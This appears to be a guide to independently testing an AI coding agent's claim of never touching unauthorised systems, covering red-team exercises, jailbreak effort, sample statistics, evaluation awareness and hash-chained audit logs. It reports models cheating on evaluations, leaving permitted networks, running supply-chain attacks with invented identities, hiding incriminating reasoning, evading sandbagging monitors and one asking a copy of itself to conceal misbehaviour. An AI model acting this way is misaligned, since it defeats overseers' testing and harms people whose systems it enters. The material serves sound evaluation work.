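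Automated attackers can make far more attempts than human testers. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) argues that existing red-teaming methods do not scale and presents a model trained to attack other models. In February 2026, UK AISI announced its own automated method, which it said could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. People and machines can also work together, as when CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find flaws in the agent itself.

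An outside assessor should be wary of using the developer's automated attacker. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, so they will tend to resist its attacks. In one of its own tests, OpenAI therefore generates half the prompts with an attacker that contributed nothing to the training data. An outside assessor has even more reason to use its own attacker. For the coding agent, people could devise the attacks and software could then try thousands of variations. The network records would provide an unambiguous score.

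Nobody accredits AI red teams the way the financial sector vets its testers. CBEST admits only accredited firms. European Union rules that have applied since 2025 require testers of selected financial firms to have suitable qualifications and insurance against negligence, and a firm that uses its own staff must hire outside testers for at least every third test. An assessor hiring a red team for the coding agent can ask for references from earlier exercises, the names of the people who will do the work, proof of insurance and a list of the red team's other business with the developer.

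### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are the written limits on an attack. They specify which systems testers may and may not attack, which methods are forbidden, when testers may work, how they must handle any data they obtain, and who on each side can stop the exercise. They also record the owners' permission, because entering a computer without it is a crime in most countries.

Human testers can read these rules and ask about doubtful cases. If the red team uses AI agents as attackers, the sandbox has to enforce the rules as well. In July, UK AISI's agents left the permitted networks even though their prompt had named those networks.

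The rules also specify which safeguards are on. Switching some off lets testers examine one layer at a time, as UK AISI did with OpenAI's biological safeguards. For the coding agent, the team could look for weaknesses with the connection filter off and then repeat every successful attack with it on.

Another choice is whether to warn the developer's staff. In CBEST and TIBER-EU tests, only a small group inside the firm knows about the exercise, so the test also shows whether the firm's defenders notice an intruder. After the attack in a TIBER-EU test, the attackers and defenders review it together step by step.

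Most AI red-team exercises are open rather than covert, which saves time. While UK AISI was testing, OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, because bans would have kept interrupting the work. By the end of that exercise, getting past all the safeguards took sophisticated methods, and the testers set off many warnings while developing such an attack. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably have flagged a real attacker and eventually led to a ban. This is plausible, but the exercise did not test it because the bans were off. A few days of covert testing with ordinary customer accounts could have tested it.

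A covert exercise needs someone at the developer who knows about it and can intervene before an employee who doesn't know calls the police or a customer. It also needs the system's configuration to stay fixed throughout. Otherwise a worried engineer might tighten the coding agent's filter on the third day, and the team would spend the rest of its time attacking a version that customers do not have.

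UK AISI also red-teams the monitors that AI companies use internally. In November 2026, it warned that the choice of attack strategy can make such tests misleading.

### How much effort, and with what access

The length of a red-team exercise can affect its findings, because safeguards that stop an attacker for one afternoon may fail the next morning. UK AISI needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The Decoder gives the same time for GPT-5.5 and adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. If the same team had stopped after five hours, it could have reported that the safeguards had held.

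The time a red team takes to achieve its first success is itself a result. The UK government reports that the time UK AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. UK AISI also found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, though only for certain kinds of malicious request. It has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. Comparing models this way requires teams with similar skill and access, which is one reason to use the same team again.

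Computing time is harder to compare. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated jailbreak searches for GPT-5.6, while its published figure for Astra is 200,000. The lower figure does not show that OpenAI tried less hard with Astra, because it covers only one part of the work and leaves out the computing that the attacking models used. OpenAI also says its newer attackers are more efficient. Outsiders can more easily interpret the hours of skilled human work and the number of people involved.

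Testers get more done per hour when they have more access. For example, a tester who can see which filter stopped an attempt knows what to change, whereas an ordinary user sees only a refusal. But real attackers may not be able to reach some of the weaknesses found this way, as OpenAI points out about UK AISI's work. CAISI first studied an early version of ChatGPT Agent to understand its design, then attacked the released product. An assessor of the coding agent could do the same and report whether someone without inside knowledge could have found each successful attack.

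### From the first attempt to the retest

The team should record every attempt, including the failures, because a list of successes alone is not enough to estimate how many weaknesses remain. Each entry needs the time, the tester, the exact input, the response, the network record and the version and settings of the product. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and found that most ask only for the model's name. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version and the route of access, such as a website or another company's product. OpenAI asks its private testers for the full course of each attack so that it can reproduce the attack.

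The developer uses severity grades to decide what to repair first. For the coding agent, the assessor could give the top grade to an attack that changes something on an unlisted system, a lower grade to one that only reads data there, and the lowest to a failed login. The assessor could raise the grade if the attacker needed no account or if the attack worked on most attempts. Any of these would still refute the claim, and the developer should not be able to restore the word "never" to it by calling a violation minor.

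If the developer's fix blocks only the exact wording that the testers used, a slightly different wording may still work. The retest should therefore include variations on the original attack, as well as legitimate tasks to check that the fix has not made the agent refuse them. OpenAI keeps old jailbreaks and tries them on new models, which catches weaknesses that return.

The retest is easily missed when a release is close. After UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI made several changes, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking how well the final version held up. OpenAI says it reproduces, repairs and retests reported jailbreaks itself. That is good practice, but an outsider who found a flaw is better placed to confirm that it has been fixed.

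After a CBEST or TIBER-EU test, a bank must write a remediation plan and share it with the authority. Under CBEST, supervisors then follow its progress. In the commissioned AI exercises described here, by contrast, the developer decided what to fix and when. A contract can copy part of the banking arrangement by setting a date for each repair, reserving paid days for the retest and letting the assessor publish a list of outstanding repairs.

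The report should state the adversary, the definition of failure, the team's size and skills, the hours spent, the access given, the safeguards in use, the number of attempts and successes, the fixes and the result of the retest. It can leave out instructions that would help an attacker. For instance, the Star's article describes UK AISI's red team getting a system to explain how to make a lethal mixture, but omits the system's name for safety reasons.

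### The charge of security theatre

In their 2024 paper *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Michael Feffer and colleagues examined published exercises and the research literature. They found that people who used the term disagreed about the purpose of the exercise, what was being tested, under what conditions, and what should happen afterwards. They argued that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every AI risk comes close to security theatre, meaning measures that reassure people without making them safer. A company could truthfully announce that dozens of experts had attacked its model, without saying what they were looking for or whether the exercise had changed anything.

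In February 2025, UK AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. It asked developers to state what their safeguards must achieve and to explain whether the evidence was good enough, and why. In May it added an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, to show developers how test results might feed into a decision.

Developers' reports have improved too. The Astra system card defines a qualifying jailbreak, describes the testers' access and separates outsiders' work from OpenAI's own. OpenAI's account of the government tests reports the kinds of fixes that followed. Reports in 2024 seldom included all of this information.

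The criticism still applies to the four private firms' work on Astra. Without their hours or team sizes, a reader cannot tell whether "no qualifying jailbreak" reflects months of work or a few afternoons. The guidance is also voluntary, and the developer writes most of the public accounts. Anthropic's bounty results show that a company can publish the number of participants and an estimate of their hours without helping attackers, so the need for secrecy is a weak excuse for omitting them.

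### Testers whom nobody commissioned

A researcher with an ordinary subscription can red-team the coding agent without permission, but may lose the account or be sued. In July 2023 many AI companies promised the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for such work. Their terms of service often prohibited it, and some companies had suspended the accounts of researchers who reported flaws. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour.

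A safe harbour is a developer's advance promise not to punish research done in good faith. The developer must promise not to sue researchers who follow published rules, such as reporting a flaw privately first and not touching other people's data. It must also promise to keep their accounts open, or to restore them quickly after an automatic ban. Researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software already have more protection, through company promises, established disclosure practices and safeguards from the US Justice Department.

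Developers object that an attacker could pose as a researcher. The rules can reduce this risk by requiring researchers to register, limit what they extract and report promptly. But registration would also discourage some honest people, especially those who fear retaliation. Of the 12 reporting channels that Longpre and colleagues compared, only three accept anonymous reports, and Anthropic's is the only one of the three run by a developer.

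A bounty programme protects and pays researchers only for work that is in scope, so it may not solve the problem. Google's programme, for example, accepts three of the four categories of prompt attack it defines. OpenAI has more than one channel for some kinds of flaw, and many researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know about the developers' channels. Somebody who caught the coding agent on a neighbour's server might reasonably be unsure whether to report it as a security flaw, a safety problem or an incident.

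The developer's promise also does not bind anyone else. If a researcher's experiment sends the coding agent into a real company's server, that company can still sue and a prosecutor can bring charges. Some material, such as images of child sexual abuse, is illegal to hold whatever the researcher's motive, and only one of the 12 channels gives guidance on it. Researchers without a commission should therefore use their own machines as targets, just as a commissioned team uses a sandbox.

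### Brief for the coding-agent exercise

The assessor could give the red team and the developer this brief:

1. The aim is to make the 1 March release act on a system that the customer has not authorised. The team imitates an outsider who can write to material the agent reads, and a dishonest customer with an ordinary account.
2. A failure is any request to an unlisted system that the network records confirm. The team counts requests that the product's filter blocks separately.
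3. Four people do the work, two of them specialists in network security and two in AI agents. None has worked for the developer in the past two years.
4. They have ten working days, or 320 hours in all, and may use their own automated attacker. They spend one day in five on ideas outside the agreed scenarios.
5. For the first five days they have the filter's rules, the chain of thought and a version with the filter off. For the last five they have what a customer has, with every safeguard on.
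6. All attacks take place inside the sandbox, against planted machines. Real customers, public code libraries and the developer's staff are out of bounds.
7. Three named people at the developer know the dates, and any of them can stop the exercise. Other staff work as usual, account bans stay on for the last five days, and nobody changes the product.
8. The team records every attempt, successful or not, and repeats each success ten times.
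9. The team reports a top-grade failure within a day and the rest at the end of each week.
10. The developer has ten working days to make repairs. The same team then has three days to retest them, using variations on the original attacks.
11. The report gives the hours, access, attempts, failures, repairs and retest results. If the team finds nothing, it states that four people failed to break the rule in 320 hours under these conditions.

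## Working out what the test results show

If the assessor finishes the 3,000 test runs and finds no unauthorised request in the network records, it can defend only an upper limit on how often the agent breaks the rule under stated conditions. The developer will want to announce that its claim has passed, but that is a broader statement than the results support.

Only 300 of the 3,000 runs can help to set the limit. For these, the assessor drew tasks at random from a month of customers' real work, rebuilt them in the sandbox and ran each one once. The assessor invented the tasks for the other runs and planted an opportunity in 1,000 of them, so they do not resemble the mix of work that customers give the agent.

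### What 300 clean runs can rule out

Let p be the share of customers' tasks on which the agent breaks the rule. The agent completes any one task cleanly with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, it completes all 300 cleanly with probability (1 − p)^300. At a violation rate of 5%, a clean set would be next to impossible, while at 0.1% it would happen about three times in four. By convention, statisticians rule out every rate at which a clean set would turn up less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore the value of p that solves this equation:

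> (1 − p)^300 = 0.05
>
> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The assessor can report, with 95% confidence, that the agent breaks the rule on fewer than about 1% of such tasks. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same answer.

A popular coding agent might carry out two million tasks a month, and 1% of two million is 20,000. The true number of violations may be zero, but 300 clean runs cannot exclude 20,000. Extra runs lower the limit only in proportion:

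| Clean runs | Upper limit on the violation rate | Violations still possible in two million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 200 |
| 6 million | 0.00005% | 1 |

The last row would take three months of the agent's entire workload, so nobody will establish "never" this way.

The runs also have to be independent. If the assessor had run 30 tasks ten times each, and the agent had done much the same thing each time it repeated a task, the 300 runs would provide little more information than 30, and the upper limit would be about 9.5%. The tasks also have to be representative. If the agent mostly misbehaves on networks with hundreds of machines and the sandbox never holds more than five, the assessor can collect clean runs indefinitely without testing the agent on networks of that size.

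Finding rare failures can take many test runs. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulated research task in which Apollo Research looked for falsified data. The older GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

### Three successes in ten

Small samples are just as uninformative when the model succeeds. The Last Ones is UK AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts.

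Three successes in ten attempts is a 30% success rate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. A true rate below 7% would produce three or more successes less than 2.5% of the time, and a true rate above 65% would produce three or fewer equally rarely. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 later succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts on the same network. Its interval runs from about 3% to 56%, so these attempts cannot show which model is the better attacker.

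Assessors do only a few runs when each one is slow and expensive. On 1 December UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* says that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

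Twelve successes in twelve runs is still compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. But the gap between the two newer models and GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to explain by chance. About ten runs can therefore reveal a large difference between models, but not a small one. Assessors who can do a few more runs can use optstop, a free tool from AISI that keeps testing where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise enough.

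### Why a red team's failures give no rate

Suppose the red team also makes 300 attempts on the coding agent and every one fails. The formula doesn't apply to these attempts, because it treats each run as a random draw from a fixed population, whereas red-teamers pursue promising ideas and drop hopeless ones. If 290 of the attempts were variations on one hidden instruction, the team tested one idea thoroughly and a few others lightly. Nobody could draw attacks at random, because no list of all possible attacks exists.

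A red team's success rate is also a poor forecast. About 3% of attempts succeeded in the 2025 Gray Swan competition, but a customer cannot infer from this that 3% of ordinary tasks will go wrong. The figure also does not give the odds that a determined attack will succeed, since an attacker who finds a method that works will keep using it.

The cost of a successful attack is more useful than the success rate. OpenAI's guidance for outside assessors, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), recommends reporting the expected cost per success where assessors can make repeated attempts. If an attack on the coding agent worked once in 100 tries and each try cost $2, an attacker would expect to pay $200 to get into somebody's server, which is a serious weakness despite the 1% success rate.

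### Estimating what two teams missed

Two red teams that work separately can provide a rough estimate of how many weaknesses neither has found. Suppose team A finds 12 ways to make the coding agent break its rule, team B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. Team B found half of team A's discoveries. If it also found half of all the weaknesses that exist, its 10 findings imply a total of 20:

> 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

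Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different weaknesses, which leaves about 4 unfound. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and checking how many marked fish are in the next.

The estimate is sensitive to the number of shared findings. With 5 it would be 24, and with 7 about 17. The assessor also has to decide beforehand what counts as one weakness, since ten rewordings of the same trick could be counted as one finding or ten. Both teams must attack the same version of the system, so the developer cannot repair anything until the second team has finished.

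A deeper problem is that some weaknesses are much harder to find than others. Suppose the agent really has 70. Ten are easy, and each team has a 3 in 4 chance of finding any one of them. The other 60 are obscure, and the chance is only 1 in 20. On average, each team would report 10.5 weaknesses and the two would share about 5.8, nearly all of them easy. This overlap makes the search look thorough, so the formula would give a total of about 19, when over 50 weaknesses remain undiscovered.

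Similar training lowers the estimate further, because the teams overlook the same attacks. The estimate can also be too high if the teams divided the work and had little chance to find the same weaknesses. If both teams searched everywhere, the assessor should treat the estimate as a minimum and report that "at least four or so" weaknesses probably remain.

### Weak elicitation

A clean run tells the assessor little if the agent never had a real chance to misbehave. For each of the 1,000 planted runs, the assessor should check whether the agent reached the opportunity, for instance whether it opened the file with the planted password. If it did so in only 400 runs, the upper limit on the misbehaviour rate for those planted tasks is about 0.75%, not the 0.3% calculated from all 1,000.

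Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Much of it concerns the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 performed better on its simulated networks when the harness condensed earlier work as the run grew longer, keeping the relevant parts. Results also depend on the token budget. In one set of UK AISI tests that OpenAI cites, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the limit. OpenAI advises assessors to report a score that is still rising at the limit as a lower bound. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI did so for Zero Energy.

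The right harness depends on the claim. OpenAI's guidance covers three kinds:

- To estimate what a model can do, the assessor uses the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably build.
- To compare models, the assessor keeps the tasks, scoring and budget the same for all of them.
- To test safeguards, the assessor uses the strongest attack that the chosen adversary could carry out.

Most of the coding-agent claim is about what the agent tends to do, and OpenAI explicitly leaves open how to evaluate that. For the 300 customer tasks, the assessor should use the product exactly as customers get it, because a stronger harness would mean testing a different agent. The red team, however, should use the best tools it can build.

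OpenAI also asks assessors of its models to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding product. This is sensible, since many users use the models there. But an assessor who used only the developer's tools and advice would depend on the developer's idea of how to get the most from the model.

Short deadlines weaken elicitation as well. NPR reports that SecureBio cut the scope of its Astra assessment and got four business days, one fewer than agreed. A voluntary standard that several assessors have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues write that rate limits on a public model can prevent an assessor from collecting enough runs for a statistically significant result.

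### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is now common enough to undermine otherwise good results. In Apollo's tests of Astra, the model's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, according to OpenAI's system card. GPT-5.5's did so in 27.7% of samples at the very high setting. Apollo had three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

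A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better, but it may also behave worse because it thinks nothing is real. UK AISI found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated before it attacked forbidden targets, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the targets are fake, the test is much weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network. But models from other developers have wrongly decided that a real system was simulated and then acted on it, so a model's belief that nothing is real offers outsiders little protection.

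Researchers disagree about how bad the situation is. In an open statement quoted by NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that evaluators are losing the ability to test models when the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, tells NPR that results are very hard to extend beyond the setting tested, but he sees fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks for some very long-term goal. Both could be right, because a model can recognise a test without having any long-term plan.

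Assessors have several ways to check whether a model suspects it is being tested, all imperfect. They can search its chain of thought for signs of suspicion and report how often these appear, but this counts only what the model writes down. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information. A fall in the count could therefore mean that models notice tests less often or that they mention it less often.

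Assessors can also set aside the runs in which the model voiced suspicion and see whether the result holds. If the coding agent mentioned a test in 40% of 3,000 clean runs, 1,800 would remain, and the upper limit for tasks like these would rise from 0.1% to about 0.17%. However, the remaining runs may be the easier ones, since a planted password tends to make an agent suspicious.

An assessor can also change one clue and keep everything else the same. For example, a planted server name ending in ".test" is safe but conspicuous. The assessor could buy an ordinary-looking domain, make it resolve only inside the sandbox, and run the same 200 tasks with each name. If violations rise when the name looks real, the original clean result was misleading.

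The most promising approach is to build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra produce that step in a reconstructed workspace. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of these tasks. This was far less than in Apollo's tests, but more than the 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI also asked another model to tell the real step from the simulated one. That model picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. An outside assessor could do the same with the coding agent's logs if the customers agreed.

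### Deliberate underperformance

A model may deliberately perform below its ability if a good score would have consequences that conflict with its goals, which researchers call sandbagging. This matters less for the coding agent's claim, which is about conduct, than for a claim that a model cannot do something. But if the developer argues that loose permission settings are harmless because the agent cannot break into a well-protected server, the assessor has to ask whether the agent's poor attempts reflected its real ability.

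Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would still answer correctly when it understood that high scores might lead the developer to delete the tested knowledge or block the model's release. OpenAI reports that it did, scoring 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on another. The model also showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples. It could have answered honestly only because it recognised the test, so the result is reassuring but not conclusive.

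OpenAI later found that Astra, when told to, could underperform in ways that monitors built to catch sandbagging did not detect. This does not show that the model does so unprompted. An assessor can look for other signs of sandbagging, such as failing easy tasks while passing harder ones of the same type. Charnock and colleagues note that access to the chain of thought helps to distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from real limits. With or without that access, the assessor should count refusals separately. If the agent declined 40 of the 300 customer tasks, the assessor should report this, because those 40 runs reveal little about how the agent behaves when it does the work.

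### Cheating, and METR's three readings

A model cheats in a capability test when it gets credit by breaking the rules or exploiting a fault in the test instead of doing the task. The result can depend on how the assessor scores such runs. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it added code to trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

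| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that its tasks can measure reliably |

Counting cheating as failure may make the estimate too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model for taking answers that no real job would contain. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

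METR considers none of the three readings a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, because other test scores and the long-term trend suggested it was not far beyond existing models. This seems reasonable, though the other scores came from OpenAI and METR's own measurement contributed little. METR was right to publish all three readings, because the first alone would not have shown the 24-fold difference caused by a scoring rule.

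AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests, with no clear link to how capable the model was. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking models afterwards is a poor check, because when AISI did so they did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often left it out of their chain of thought. AISI therefore uses an automated monitor and reads transcripts by hand, and it treats the rates it detects as minimums. CAISI has built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating.

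For the coding agent, a cheating attempt may itself be the violation. If the agent leaves its task and looks for the answer on the assessor's scoring machine, it has acted on a system that is not on the list. The assessor should decide before testing whether to count such attempts as violations, and should include the scoring machine in the network records. The assessor should also not discard a run just because the task was broken. In one of AISI's tests, a setup mistake had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's infrastructure. Although that run was useless as a measure of hacking skill, it revealed a great deal about how the model behaves when it is stuck.

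### From the test to customers' networks

UK AISI's simulations of attacks by Astra show how much a result can depend on the test conditions. The institute gave models difficult security exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be available by accident. Other language models simulated every tool and website, so nothing real was at risk, unlike in the institute's 122 internet-connected runs. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive the software's developers.

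OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity, were off. The 29.2% is good evidence that the filters matter, because the model will sometimes attempt these attacks without them. It is not an estimate of how often Astra attempts them for customers, who have the filters on and mostly set ordinary tasks.

The instructions also made a large difference. In the results that OpenAI published with Astra's release, UK AISI counted out-of-scope behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. A drop this large is a strong reason to keep the customers' own wording in the coding-agent test. The 12% and the later 29.2% may reflect different versions of the test or different ways of counting, so neither should be treated as the single rate for Astra.

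OpenAI had run a similar test of its own. It gave Astra extremely hard hacking problems and planted a second, forbidden route to an answer in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden route in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that Astra's result comes from two planted services in one kind of challenge and does not show that Astra would respect every boundary, and UK AISI's result supports this warning.

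Overall figures can also hide the behaviour that matters most for a particular claim. In OpenAI's replay of its staff's coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was flagged more often for searching for credentials. An assessor of the coding agent should pay more attention to that category than to the total, because an agent that searches for credentials is more likely to get into a server it should not use.

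A test can be easier than real life as well as harder. In Zero Energy, a faulty router setting let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines at the edge of the network. The models did the rest themselves, but their success does not show that they could have got in from outside. Help Net Security reports that the network also had no human or AI defenders and was far smaller and tidier than most companies' networks.

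### Why one failure proves more than many clean runs

One confirmed violation refutes the claim for the version tested, however many other runs are clean. Before reporting it, the assessor should check that the server was missing from the task's list and that the agent was the 1 March release. The violation still counts if the developer objects that the agent knew it was in a test, because the agent contacted a system it had no permission to use. The objection is fair when it concerns how often customers will see the behaviour. A single violation does not give that rate either, so the team repeats each successful attempt.

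A clean result may mean that the agent is safe, or only that the assessor ran too few tasks, had too little access, missed an attack that would have worked or tested a version that customers no longer have. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI caught and reported the misbehaviour. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Fewer violations are more reassuring if the assessor can also explain what changed, for example by showing that a new filter blocks the old attacks.

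The assessor should report the customer tasks, the planted tasks and the red team's work separately, since only the customer tasks support a rate. Next to the rate should stand the number of violations it would still allow in a month, the share of runs in which the agent mentioned a test, and the number of refusals. The central finding could then read:

> We ran the agent once on each of 300 tasks drawn at random from business customers' work in February, using the 1 March release with all safeguards on. We found no requests to unauthorised systems in the network records. We are therefore 95% confident that the agent makes such a request in fewer than 1% of similar tasks, provided it behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test.

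## Keeping an audit log that outsiders can check

The 300 clean runs show how the coding agent behaves in a sandbox. To find out what it has done in customers' networks, the assessor reads the agent's logs from the 50 customers it picked. The developer keeps these logs, so it could have removed an awkward entry before the assessor arrived, or never recorded the event at all. Cryptography can expose a removal with little extra work, but it helps much less with an event that nobody recorded.

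### What to record

A good log lets a stranger reconstruct a task without asking the developer what happened. For the coding agent, that takes seven kinds of information:

| What to record | Example | Why the assessor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and configuration | 1 March release, business settings, filter on | Links the behaviour to a version |
| Instructions | The task, the list of authorised systems, and any files and web pages the agent read | Shows what the customer authorised and whether somebody tricked the agent |
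| Tool calls and results | Remote login to build-7, accepted | Shows what the agent did |
| Permissions | The passwords and network routes open to the agent at that moment | Shows what it could have reached |
| Human approvals | Who approved which exact command, and when | An approval for one server does not cover another |
| Safeguard decisions | Filter blocked a request to build-9 | The assessor counts blocked requests separately |
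| Errors and gaps | Recorder offline from 02:10 to 02:25 | Separates an idle agent from an unwatched one |

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Every entry has eleven compulsory fields, including the time, the agent's version, the type of action and its outcome. Permitted outcomes include "denied", which would cover a request that the filter stopped. But the model's name is optional, so a developer that kept the agent's version number the same could swap the underlying model without leaving a trace. For a tool call, the compulsory details are the tool's name and a fingerprint of the parameters. An assessor could see from these that the coding agent had used its remote-login tool but not which machine it had logged in to, so the developer also has to keep the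 original text of the parameters.

Errors deserve more detail in the log than they usually get. *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German engineering association VDE, describes a draft international standard under which logs record retries, fallback measures and recovery steps. This detail would help with the coding agent, because an agent may look for another way in after its first attempt fails.

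### Where to keep it, and for how long

Like a sandbox's monitor, the recorder has to be out of the agent's reach, on a separate machine and under an account the agent cannot use. It should accept new entries but no changes to old ones. It should also store whatever the agent writes as plain data, because otherwise the agent could print a line that looks like a log entry, and a later reader might mistake it for a real one.

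The best place for the recorder is between the agent and its tools, where it can write an entry before each command runs and block the command if the write fails. This slows the agent a little and stops it when the recorder fails. A developer that finds this too disruptive could apply the rule only to commands that use the network, which would still cover most of the coding-agent claim.

European law requires logs from some systems to be kept for at least six months, which is short for an investigation. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August, and a company that deleted its logs after six months would by then have had no record of the incident. Thirteen months would suit the coding agent better, because it covers a yearly assessment with a month to spare.

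A log this detailed will contain customers' code, staff names and sometimes passwords. Under *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), another proposal to the IETF, the software blanks out any input whose label contains a word such as "password", "token" or "secret". That rule misses a password that the agent typed in the middle of a command.

Sharif's draft keeps personal data out of the log by storing fingerprints of the inputs and outputs instead of the text. This works for long, unpredictable documents but poorly for short ones. For example, the older system of internet addresses has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so a computer can fingerprint every one and look for a match. Adding a secret random value to each text before fingerprinting it prevents this.

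A better arrangement for the coding agent is to encrypt each customer's text with a separate key and log only the fingerprint of the encrypted text. If a customer later has a right to deletion, the developer destroys that customer's key. Nobody can then read the text, but the fingerprints still match the encrypted text. A dishonest developer could destroy evidence in the same way, so every deletion needs its own log entry with a date and a reason.

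### A chain of hashes

The fingerprints are hashes, like those that identify the software in an enclave. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a text of any length into 32 bytes, usually printed as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it. With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data end to end:

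> h₁ = H(entry 1)
>
> h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ entry 2)
>
> h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ entry 3)
>
> h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ entry 4)

Suppose the coding agent's log of one short task has four entries, and the developer later changes entry 3 to "Agent reads repo-1 again". The hashes in this table are invented and cut to four characters:

| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Correct hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer authorises repo-1 | 4b1d | 4b1d |
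| 2 | Agent reads repo-1 | 90fe | 90fe |
| 3 | Agent logs in to build-7 | c37a | 18d2 |
| 4 | Agent finishes the task | 6e05 | a94c |

If the developer changes the text but not the stored hashes, anyone who recomputes the chain gets 18d2 at entry 3, where the log has c37a. The assessor can tell from the mismatch that somebody has altered the record.

A more careful developer would also replace the last two hashes. The log would then end in a94c, every hash would match, and nobody could detect the change from the log alone. Computing the hashes requires no secret, so the log's keeper can do it as easily as anyone else.

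The remedy is to give the latest hash to somebody else. If the customer received 6e05 when the task finished, they can detect the rewrite because the altered log ends in a different hash. To avoid detection, the developer would have to find a false history that still produces 6e05, which is not feasible with full-length hashes. A single hash held by someone else protects every entry before it, however many there are.

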